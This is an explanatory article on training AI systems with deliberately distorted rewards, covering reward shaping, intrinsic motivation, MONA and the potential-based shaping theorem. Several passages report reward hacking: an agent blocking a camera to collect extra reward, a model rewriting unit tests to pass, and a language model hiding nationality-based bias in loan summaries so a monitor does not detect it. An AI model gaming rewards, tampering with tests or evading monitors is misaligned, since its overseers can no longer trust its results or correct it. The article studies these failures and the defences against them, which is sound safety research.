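# Training on Intentionally Wrong Rewards and Checking What Was Learned

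## What is an intentionally wrong reward?

An intentionally wrong reward is a training signal that the developer of an AI system uses despite knowing that it differs from what the finished system should do. Such rewards are common. For example, a robot that should reach a door gets points for every step towards it, a game-playing program gets points for entering rooms it has not seen before, and a language model that should solve mathematics problems gets a small bonus for setting out its answer in the right format. Developers use these rewards because a system often learns faster with them, and sometimes learns nothing without them. Researchers in AI safety are interested in how they affect the finished system, because a system that has learned to chase a bonus might go on chasing it.

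Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". At the start the thermostat has no such rule and turns the heater on and off more or less at random. Over many attempts, training makes the choices that led to reward more likely.

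Training aims to raise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off, and γ is 0.9. Starting from 65°F, the policy above receives a reward of 0 for three steps (at 65, 66 and 67 degrees) and 1 at every step after that, for a return of 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29. A policy that lets the room cool for one step before heating it reaches the comfortable band two steps later, so its return is 5.90.

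A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the sensible policy, it is 7.29 at 65°F, 9 at 67°F and 10 at 68°F. The value at 67°F is high even though the reward there is zero, because reward is one step away. Many systems learn an estimate of this function and use it to evaluate an action before its consequences are known.

Language models fit the same scheme with some changes. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, then to imitate good example answers, and usually train it with rewards only after that. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches each part of the scheme to a part of language model training. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself.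 The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, when the whole answer receives one score. The discount factor is commonly 1 because answers have finite length.

That score can come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another language model acting as judge. For problems with checkable answers, Lambert describes the core loop as sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating.

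In both the thermostat and the language model, the reward is normally used in the update rule, not as an input to the network. The update rule makes actions more or less probable according to the return that followed them. A reward therefore strengthens whatever mechanism in the network produced the rewarded behaviour, and more than one mechanism could have done so.

### Goal, signal, best score and learned objective

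Reinforcement learning has a habit of treating reward and goal as one thing. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the "reward hypothesis", which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. As a way of stating a problem this works well. As a description of a trained system it runs together four things that can all differ:

- The **true objective** is what the developer wants the finished system to do or bring about.
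- The **training signal** is the reward or loss that training actually optimises. (A loss is a score that training pushes down.)
- The **best-scoring behaviour** is whatever would earn the most on that signal, whether or not the system ever finds it.
- The **learned objective** is the goal that best explains and predicts what the trained system does, including in situations that training never contained.

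Suppose parents want their daughter to become an adult who reads widely and with pleasure, and they pay her a dollar for every book she finishes. The payment is intentionally wrong because they know that finished books are not what they care about. She would earn the most by racing through thirty-page picture books, which would do little for her reading, but she never thinks of that. She picks detective novels, earns perhaps a dollar a week, and after some months her learned objective is to find out who did it, rather than to earn money or exploit the payment scheme. This is not quite her parents' aim either, since it will not motivate her to finish a history book. As long as the payments continue and the shelf holds only detective novels, her parents could easily mistake her for a girl who loves every kind of book.

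The example can illustrate two failures often discussed in AI safety. *Reward hacking* means getting high reward in a way that the developer did not want, as with the picture books. *Goal misgeneralisation* means competently pursuing a goal in new situations when that goal matched the intended one only during training. An example would be a student who once seemed to love books, but who now searches the university library skilfully for detective novels and nothing else.

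### Deliberate distortion and honest mistakes

Many wrong rewards are accidents. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claims to be both a god and a prophet and the model warmly agrees. He notes that preference data can reinforce this kind of behaviour if it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. In that case, a reward meant to capture what people want from an assistant captures something else.

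A deliberately distorted reward differs from a mistaken one in what the developer knows beforehand. The update rule is the same for both. The distinction is not sharp, because anyone who trains on a model of human preferences knows that it is only a proxy, and Lambert calls over-optimisation of such a proxy unavoidable. But that developer cannot say in advance where the proxy goes wrong, whereas someone who adds a bonus for novelty can write down before training starts how the reward differs from the intended one. The developer can therefore choose a distortion whose effect on the best policy is predictable, and can test the finished system for the particular tendency that the bonus might have taught.

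Designers can know that a reward differs from their goal and still not foresee what behaviour it will produce. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot whose designers deliberately gave it a bonus for moving towards a goal. Contrary to their intention, the robot rode in small circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly and never reaching the goal.

### The main kinds

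A common reason to distort the signal is *sparse reward*, meaning the true reward is zero in almost every situation. If the thermostat starts in a cabin at 20°F and switches the heater on and off at random, the cabin may never get close to 70°F. Every attempt then scores zero, so training has no basis for favoring good attempts over bad ones. The developer could respond in several ways.

| Kind of distortion | What the developer changes | With the thermostat |
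|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds reward for progress towards the goal | A small reward for each degree gained |
| Intrinsic reward | Adds reward that depends on the learner's own state of knowledge, such as novelty or prediction error | A bonus for temperatures that have rarely occurred so far |
| Auxiliary loss | Adds a further training target beside the main one | The network must also predict the next temperature |
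| Curriculum | Selects or orders the practice tasks, usually from easy to hard | Practice starts at 67°F, later at 50°F, finally at 20°F |
| Knowingly false or gameable reward | Gives a reward that is partly or wholly incorrect, or easy to cheat | Reward depends on a sensor that sits on the heater |

*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) presents shaping, intrinsic motivation and auxiliary learning as responses to sparse reward, as in the board game Go, where the reward comes only at the end. Shaping rewards and intrinsic rewards are both *pseudo-rewards*, which are rewards that a developer adds to the task's own to guide learning. A simple intrinsic reward is the exploration bonus that Murphy describes, which is large when the agent has seldom tried a given action in a given state. He writes that the bonus will "hopefully" lead the agent to learn something useful about the world. It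 may not, because the bonus rewards unfamiliarity, and whether the unfamiliar thing is useful depends on the task.

Auxiliary losses and curricula don't change the reward function. They belong in the table because they make training optimise something other than performance on the final task. An auxiliary loss trains the model to make an extra prediction, and a curriculum trains it on an easier or different set of problems.

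Language-model training is full of such additions. Among the common practices that Lambert lists for reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) are small rewards for correct format, rewards for not switching languages midway, and penalties for length. Many developers also filter the problems by difficulty and keep those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Training on human preferences usually includes a further term. Instead of the reward r alone, it maximises

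r − β · KL,

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. No user cares about that distance. The term is there because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. Some of these additions are hardly wrong at all, since a developer may well want answers in a single language. Others are purely instruments of training.

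Researchers use intentionally wrong rewards to find out what a model learns from a bad signal. A developer may also keep a test suite with known loopholes because a better one would cost too much.

### A reward the designer needs and does not want

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of future AI built on principles like the brain's, states the safety worry most directly, using curiosity as his example. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he argues that a learner starting from nothing does not yet know that information is useful, so its designers may have to reward it for seeking it. He expects that without this reward, the learner would never become an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do things like invent technologies and carry out complex projects).

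The tenth post, *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), describes the downside of a curiosity reward. The designers may have wanted a better solar cell, for example, but a system motivated to satisfy its own curiosity may sacrifice things people care about far more. In Byrnes's deliberately extreme example, an AGI is so fascinated by patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more digits. He thinks developers could probably switch the curiosity reward off once the system is capable enough, but he has no good answer on when to do so.

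By an "innate drive" Byrnes means a component of the reward function. In what follows, a *drive* is a trained system's lasting tendency to seek something for its own sake and not as a means to the task. The worry is that a reward component will produce a drive.

The argument's first premise is a conjecture, and Byrnes puts a question mark beside curiosity in his table of what general intelligence requires. Lambert's list of common practices for reasoning models contains no curiosity bonus. This does not refute Byrnes, because those models begin with a great deal of knowledge from training on text, while his argument concerns learners that begin with none. He also insists that language models and reinforcement-learning agents are too different for lessons about one to apply easily to the other. The argument does not depend on curiosity in particular, because the same problem arises with any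 reward that a developer adds to improve capability but would not want the finished system to pursue.

Byrnes divides alignment problems into outer and inner. *Outer alignment* means that the reward function gives rewards that agree with what the designer wants. *Inner alignment* means that the learned value function rates plans in agreement with the reward they would eventually bring. In *Reward Function Design*, a collection of excerpts from his essays, he also calls outer alignment failures reward hacking and inner alignment failures goal misgeneralisation. It is an outer failure when a model earns its reward for passing unit tests by replacing the tests with ones that always succeed. His example of an inner failure is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they have come to value other things, although taking it would bring a strong reward in the brain's own terms.

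A developer who uses an intentionally wrong reward gives up outer alignment, at least in part, from the start. Perfect inner alignment would not fix this, because a system that valued exactly what its curiosity bonus rewarded would value the wrong thing. The developer instead relies on the distortion not changing which policy is best, on the system acquiring the skill without the drive, or on later training with a better signal removing any drive that has formed. The people who refuse the drug show that what a learner values can differ from what its reward favours, but the difference won't necessarily be the one the developer hopes for. Anyone who trains a system this way therefore needs to find out what it learned to pursue and whether it still pursues that after the reward is removed.

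## Why can a wrong reward train a better agent than the right one?

Developers accept the risk of teaching an unwanted drive because the right reward often trains a poor agent. Sparse rewards show this most clearly. Suppose a task requires 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward of 1 only if all 20 are correct. A learner that starts by choosing at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. It has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at all in 10,000 attempts, and until it succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce. Faster computers barely help, because with ten times as many attempts, the task can be only about three choices longer for the same chance of success.

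Now suppose the developer gives a reward of 0.05 for each correct choice, immediately after the learner makes it. The learner can work out each choice separately in at most two tries, so 40 tries are enough. But developers seldom know the correct steps. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a designer who rewards a chess program for capturing the opponent's queen as well as for winning. The designer is guessing that capturing the queen usually leads to a win, but sometimes the opponent offers the queen as a trap.

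How sparse a reward is also depends on the learner. A learner that already gets each choice right 90 per cent of the time gets all 20 choices right in about 12 per cent of its attempts, which is often enough to learn from the reward. This helps explain why language models, already trained on text, can often learn from a single score per answer.

### The optimal reward problem

If the best reward depends on the learner, a designer can treat the reward as one more setting to tune. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a precise problem. They separated the *fitness function*, which scores the agent by the designer's standards, from the reward function that the agent learns from. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward that makes a given learner score highest on fitness:

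r* = arg max over r ∈ R of E[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- A is the learner, including its algorithm and all its settings, and A(r) is the same learner using reward r.
- R is the set of reward functions that the designer is willing to consider.
- M is an environment, and P gives the probability of each environment that the agent might face.
- h is a history, meaning everything the agent observes and does over its lifetime. ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the probability distribution over histories when A(r) acts in M.
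- F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and histories.
- "arg max" picks out the reward r* for which this average is highest.

In the example of the parents who pay their daughter to read, A is the daughter, r is a payment scheme, h is everything she goes on to read, and F measures how widely and happily she reads. The parents choose r for its effect on F, but the daughter responds only to r.

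If R includes the reward equal to fitness, r* can't do worse than that reward, because the designer could have chosen it. Experiments are needed to show whether another reward does strictly better.

### Paying for things that add no fitness

Singh and colleagues tried this in a simulated 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness each time it ate. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

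The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though thirst is not part of the fitness function. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a thirst penalty. Performance peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and some rewards made avoiding thirst so valuable that the agent did not eat often enough.

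A second experiment put the food in boxes, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes it in more detail. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes and was ready when the food arrived. With the best fitness-based reward, it began to learn what boxes were for only at step 10,000.

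Their most lopsided result comes from a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the agent can't detect it without standing on the same square. The agent plans with a model that treats its current observation as all it needs to know. This is a mistake, because where the worm could be depends on where the agent has already looked. The researchers considered rewards of the form

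r = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this place. The second term pays the agent for doing what it has not done recently.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (doing something not done recently) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
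| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what its designer cared about did far worse than one that moved at random. Its faulty model predicted food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on variety as on worms.

Singh and colleagues also propose this as an explanation of animal motivation, with evolution as the designer. Sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. An animal that understood the world perfectly wouldn't need these intermediate rewards and could simply aim to have descendants.

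### The advantage comes from the learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that rewarding something other than success makes up for limits on what a *bounded* agent can compute, represent or learn. They returned to the corridors, this time letting the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From some positions, reaching and eating the worm took eight steps. An agent that plans three steps ahead from there finds no reward in any of its plans, so it picks an action at random. Adding a reward for variety makes it explore systematically until it can reach and eat a worm within three steps.

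At a planning depth of zero, the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so changing the reward made no difference. At intermediate depths, the best reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. At depth eight and beyond, it gave no advantage because the true reward already produced optimal behaviour. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent never gains from a wrong reward. This is close to true by definition, since no other reward can improve an agent that already finds the behaviour that scores highest on the designer's goal.

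A wrong reward can also make up for limits other than short planning. In another of their grids, the shortest route to the food led through a dark room in which the agent could not tell two squares apart. With the true reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward penalised it for entering places that its own model predicted badly. The agent then walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. A wrong reward does not always make up for so much of the limit. In the version of the corridors with hidden worms, the agent with the best reward ate 0.075 worms per step, while an agent that kept track of where it had looked ate 0.115.

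The researchers built these small worlds to bring out particular weaknesses, so the results show that the effect can be large, not that it usually is. Sorg and colleagues also found the effect in one standard test, in which the agent swings a two-part arm above a line. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting of the agent's value function except the coarsest.

These comparisons also ignore the computing time spent searching for a reward, which is substantial when the search tries 54,000 of them. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) accounted for this time by having the agent divide its computing time between planning and looking for a better reward. In a small foraging task, the search improved performance when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the agent did better by planning with the true reward. In the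 board game Othello, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the same planning settings, but the agent still played better than a conventional one given equal time.

### Clipped rewards and shorter horizons

Some common changes to the true reward help by stabilizing training rather than by improving exploration. DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. A single success can be worth 1 point in one game and several hundred in another, and larger rewards cause larger changes to the network. Clipping keeps these changes stable and allows the same settings to work across many games, but the agent can no longer distinguish a small success from a big one. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both are worth 1, so the agent gains little by chasing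 ghosts.

Developers also train with a smaller discount factor, γ, than the task calls for. Sorg notes that designers frequently train agents on discounted reward but judge them on the undiscounted total, because Q-learning needs discounting to converge in many environments. A smaller γ also limits the effect of errors. If the learner's estimate of each step's reward is off by up to ε, its estimate of the return can be off by ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99 but only 10ε when γ is 0.9. For similar reasons, the shorter horizon that a smaller γ creates can keep the learner from overfitting to quirks of limited data.

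Lowering the discount factor γ also has a drawback, because the agent may pass up a larger reward that comes later. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 5 in twenty steps. With γ at 0.99, the later reward is worth 5 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 4.1, so the agent waits. With γ at 0.9, it is worth about 0.6, so the agent takes the immediate reward.

### MONA: a short horizon for safety

Shortsightedness can also be useful when a developer does not trust the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use it against *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action makes it possible to collect undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with

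r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must judge whether the action looks like a good idea, without using its actual results. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, provided the overseer can see the point of each step. But it gains nothing from setting up a later hack that the overseer would not approve of. The wrong rewards in the corridors made up for a short planning horizon that the agent already had. MONA imposes one deliberately, and then uses approval to make up for it.

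One of the tests is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to deliver one box, after which the camera ends the episode, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. This was an easy case for MONA because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way.

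Farquhar and colleagues also tested a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model learned to summarise the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, so it scored above 0.4 without triggering the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions. The hack returned when approval was calculated by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result,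 because the summary was again rewarded for its consequences.

MONA limits an agent's capability because it can't teach a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that experts at first took for a blunder. They prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval is perfect, and does at least as well as a given expert if the approval correctly reflects how that expert would continue. The loss in capability therefore depends on the overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from trained classifiers, the best version never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of how much capability is lost, because these runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

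MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues meant it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### As the learner improves

If a wrong reward helps because the learner is limited, the best wrong reward changes when the limits do. Sorg shows this in a grid where eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1. Worms are easy to eat, but to get a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, keeping the environment and learning algorithm the same. For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that lived almost entirely on worms, and from 26,000 steps it produced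 one that fished. A developer who tuned the reward on short runs and then trained for longer could therefore end up with an agent that eats worms even though it had ample time to learn to fish.

A reward that helps a weak learner can also harm a stronger one. The best reward in the hidden-worm corridors gave up to 0.989 per step for variety and only 0.147 for a worm. This helped an agent that would otherwise have got stuck. A much better planner would get most of its reward from varying its movements, and it should skip a worm whenever reaching it meant losing more than 0.147 in variety reward. Given the true reward, the same planner would hunt worms. Since developers generally try to make their learners stronger, they would have to keep revising such a reward or remove it before it became harmful. The alternative is to add only rewards that can't change the best policy, however capable the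 learner becomes.

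## When does reward shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

Researchers have known since 1999 how to build a bonus for progress that cannot change the best policy. The simulated bicycle mentioned earlier, which circled instead of reaching its goal, prompted this work. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem that followed, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading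 away.

### Why circling pays

A two-state task is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose state A is two steps from the goal and state B is one step from it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight from A to the goal gives a discounted return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while going back and forth between A and B gives no reward.

Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal. Going straight there earns 1 on the first step and 1 + 3 on the second, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Going back and forth for ever earns 1 on every other step:

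1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Circling is now the best policy, and a more capable learner would only find it sooner.

Penalizing the agent by 1 for each step away from the goal almost solves this. But the penalty comes one step after the bonus, so discounting reduces its value at the start of the loop to 0.9, and the agent still gains 0.1 from every loop. To remove this gain, the designer has to reduce the bonus for arriving at B to 0.9 and keep the penalty for leaving at 1.

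### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the bonus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

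In the example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B earns 0.9. Moving back earns −1, which is discounted to −0.9 at the start of the loop, so the loop earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Moving from B to the goal earns 3 − 1 = 2, so going straight there from A is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7, which is its true value.

| Behaviour, starting from A | True reward only | With a bonus of 1 per step closer | With the potential-based bonus |
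|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

The proof adds up the bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the agent might take:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on. After T steps, all that remains is

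γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, this is true however the environment responds to the agent's actions, so the designer can rely on it without understanding the environment.

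Since every return shifts by the same amount, the bonus also preserves the gaps between policies. A policy whose return was 0.3 below the best policy's is still 0.3 below it. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2025, traces a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

A designer could also use the theorem to fix the chess program that gets a reward for capturing the queen. If "has captured the queen" were a potential, the program would gain the reward when it captured the queen and lose it again, allowing for discounting, by the end of the game, so falling for a trap would earn it nothing overall.

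### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other bonus on transitions between states may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the task. Such a bonus can still be harmless. If the goal in the example gave a reward of 4 instead of 3, going straight there with the flat bonus would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which beats circling. But the designer has to know the goal's reward to be sure of this, while a potential-based bonus is safe whatever that reward is.

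The designer can also multiply the whole reward by a positive number without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. These changes also limit what an observer can infer about an agent's reward from its behaviour.

### Choosing a potential

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some are far more useful than others. Ng and colleagues recommended a potential that approximates the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state. In the example, these values are 2.7 for A and 3 for B. With these values as potentials, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0, moving from B to the goal earns 3 − 3 = 0, and moving from B back to A earns 0.9 × 2.7 − 3 = −0.57. An agent that looks only one step ahead can act perfectly, because each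 mistake immediately earns a negative reward.

A designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this number as the potential. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

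### The bonus as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simple description of what such a bonus does to a learner. His proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the learner's current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the learner moves this estimate a little in the direction of the error

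r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward it has just received and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Wiewiora compared two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its designer has added Φ(s) to its initial Q-values for each state s. Their errors are

- with the bonus: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
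- with the different starting values: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression in a different order. Both learners therefore make the same update at every step, and their tables always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it does not affect which action has the highest value. The two learners behave identically under any action-selection rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values, which includes nearly all rules in common use.

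A potential-based bonus is thus an initial guess about how good each state is. In the example, the learner begins as if B were worth 1, and experience raises this to 3. If the designer had given A a potential of 5, the learner would overrate A at first, and experience would lower the estimate to 2.7. Wiewiora concluded that designers of tabular learners could set the initial values instead of using the bonus.

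Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the time is polynomial. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) accordingly warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the best policy stays the same.

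The equivalence means that a tabular learner with enough experience overwrites the guess, so the bonus leaves no lasting unwanted drive. The exact equivalence does not carry over to neural networks, because they do not store a separate value for each state. The theorem also concerns only the best-scoring behaviour. It shows that training gives no advantage to a policy that chases the bonus, but it does not show which goal a network will have learned when training stops.

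### How an episode ends

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) left over in the proof vanishes only if the task never ends. If episodes end, the term depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. Suppose a ditch beside B ends the episode and gives no reward, but the designer has carelessly assigned it a potential of 5. Falling into the ditch from B earns 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, while reaching the goal earns only 2.

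According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Grześ proposed the standard remedy in 2017, which is to require that the potential be zero wherever an episode ends. For tasks of fixed length, *Reward Shaping* proves the theorem by working backwards from the last step. The potential can change from step to step, provided the designer subtracts whatever potential is left at the end.

Sources differ on how to set the potential when a time limit interrupts an episode. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) say it must be zero there too. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) treat the interruption as part of training, not the end of the task, so they leave the potential as it is. They calculate that with γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, this can shift an episode's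 return by at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

The zero rule can give an agent a bonus for causing a disaster. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, so it is negative everywhere except at the goal. Any event that ends the episode then raises the potential to zero and earns the agent a positive bonus. In *Reward Machines* (2020), for example, an agent that should fetch coffee receives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration.

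Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the consequences in a 9 × 9 grid divided by a strip of lava with a single gap. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, because the bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total whether it ends in the lava or at the goal. But early in training, an agent has not yet learned what it gives up by dying. With straight-line distance as the potential, agents died in the lava more than twice as often during this period.

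*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. Under that rule, an episode that almost reached the goal has the same return as one that made no progress. Keeping the final potential makes the return reflect how close the agent came, which can speed up learning but may change the best policy.

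### Potentials that change during training

Developers often want to improve a potential as training proceeds, or to fade it out once the agent no longer needs it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews what remains of the guarantee in such cases. The central result is one that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. The potential can change at every step k if the bonus is

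γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

so that the agent pays on leaving a state exactly the potential it was credited with on arriving there.

This complicates fading out a bonus. Multiplying the whole bonus by a weight w that falls over time can stop the bonuses from cancelling. For example, suppose the agent receives 0.9 for moving from A to B at full weight, and the weight drops to zero before it moves back. The return move then carries no penalty to offset the 0.9. The correct bonus, γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s), applies the new weight to the state the agent enters, so it is zero for that first step. Changing the weight only between episodes is also safe, because the bonuses within each episode then cancel as usual.

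In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential and claimed that it preserved the best policy. Bahrpeyma recounts how Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the best policy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. Their replacement leaves the reward alone and uses the advice to influence which actions the agent tries, gradually reducing this influence to zero.

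Many modern systems also store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly, so the memory fills up with bonuses computed from outdated potentials. If the developer updates the potential for the state the agent entered but not for the one it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both makes the bonus valid again, but changes the values the network is learning each time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma finds no way of storing transitions that avoids all these problems without some other drawback.

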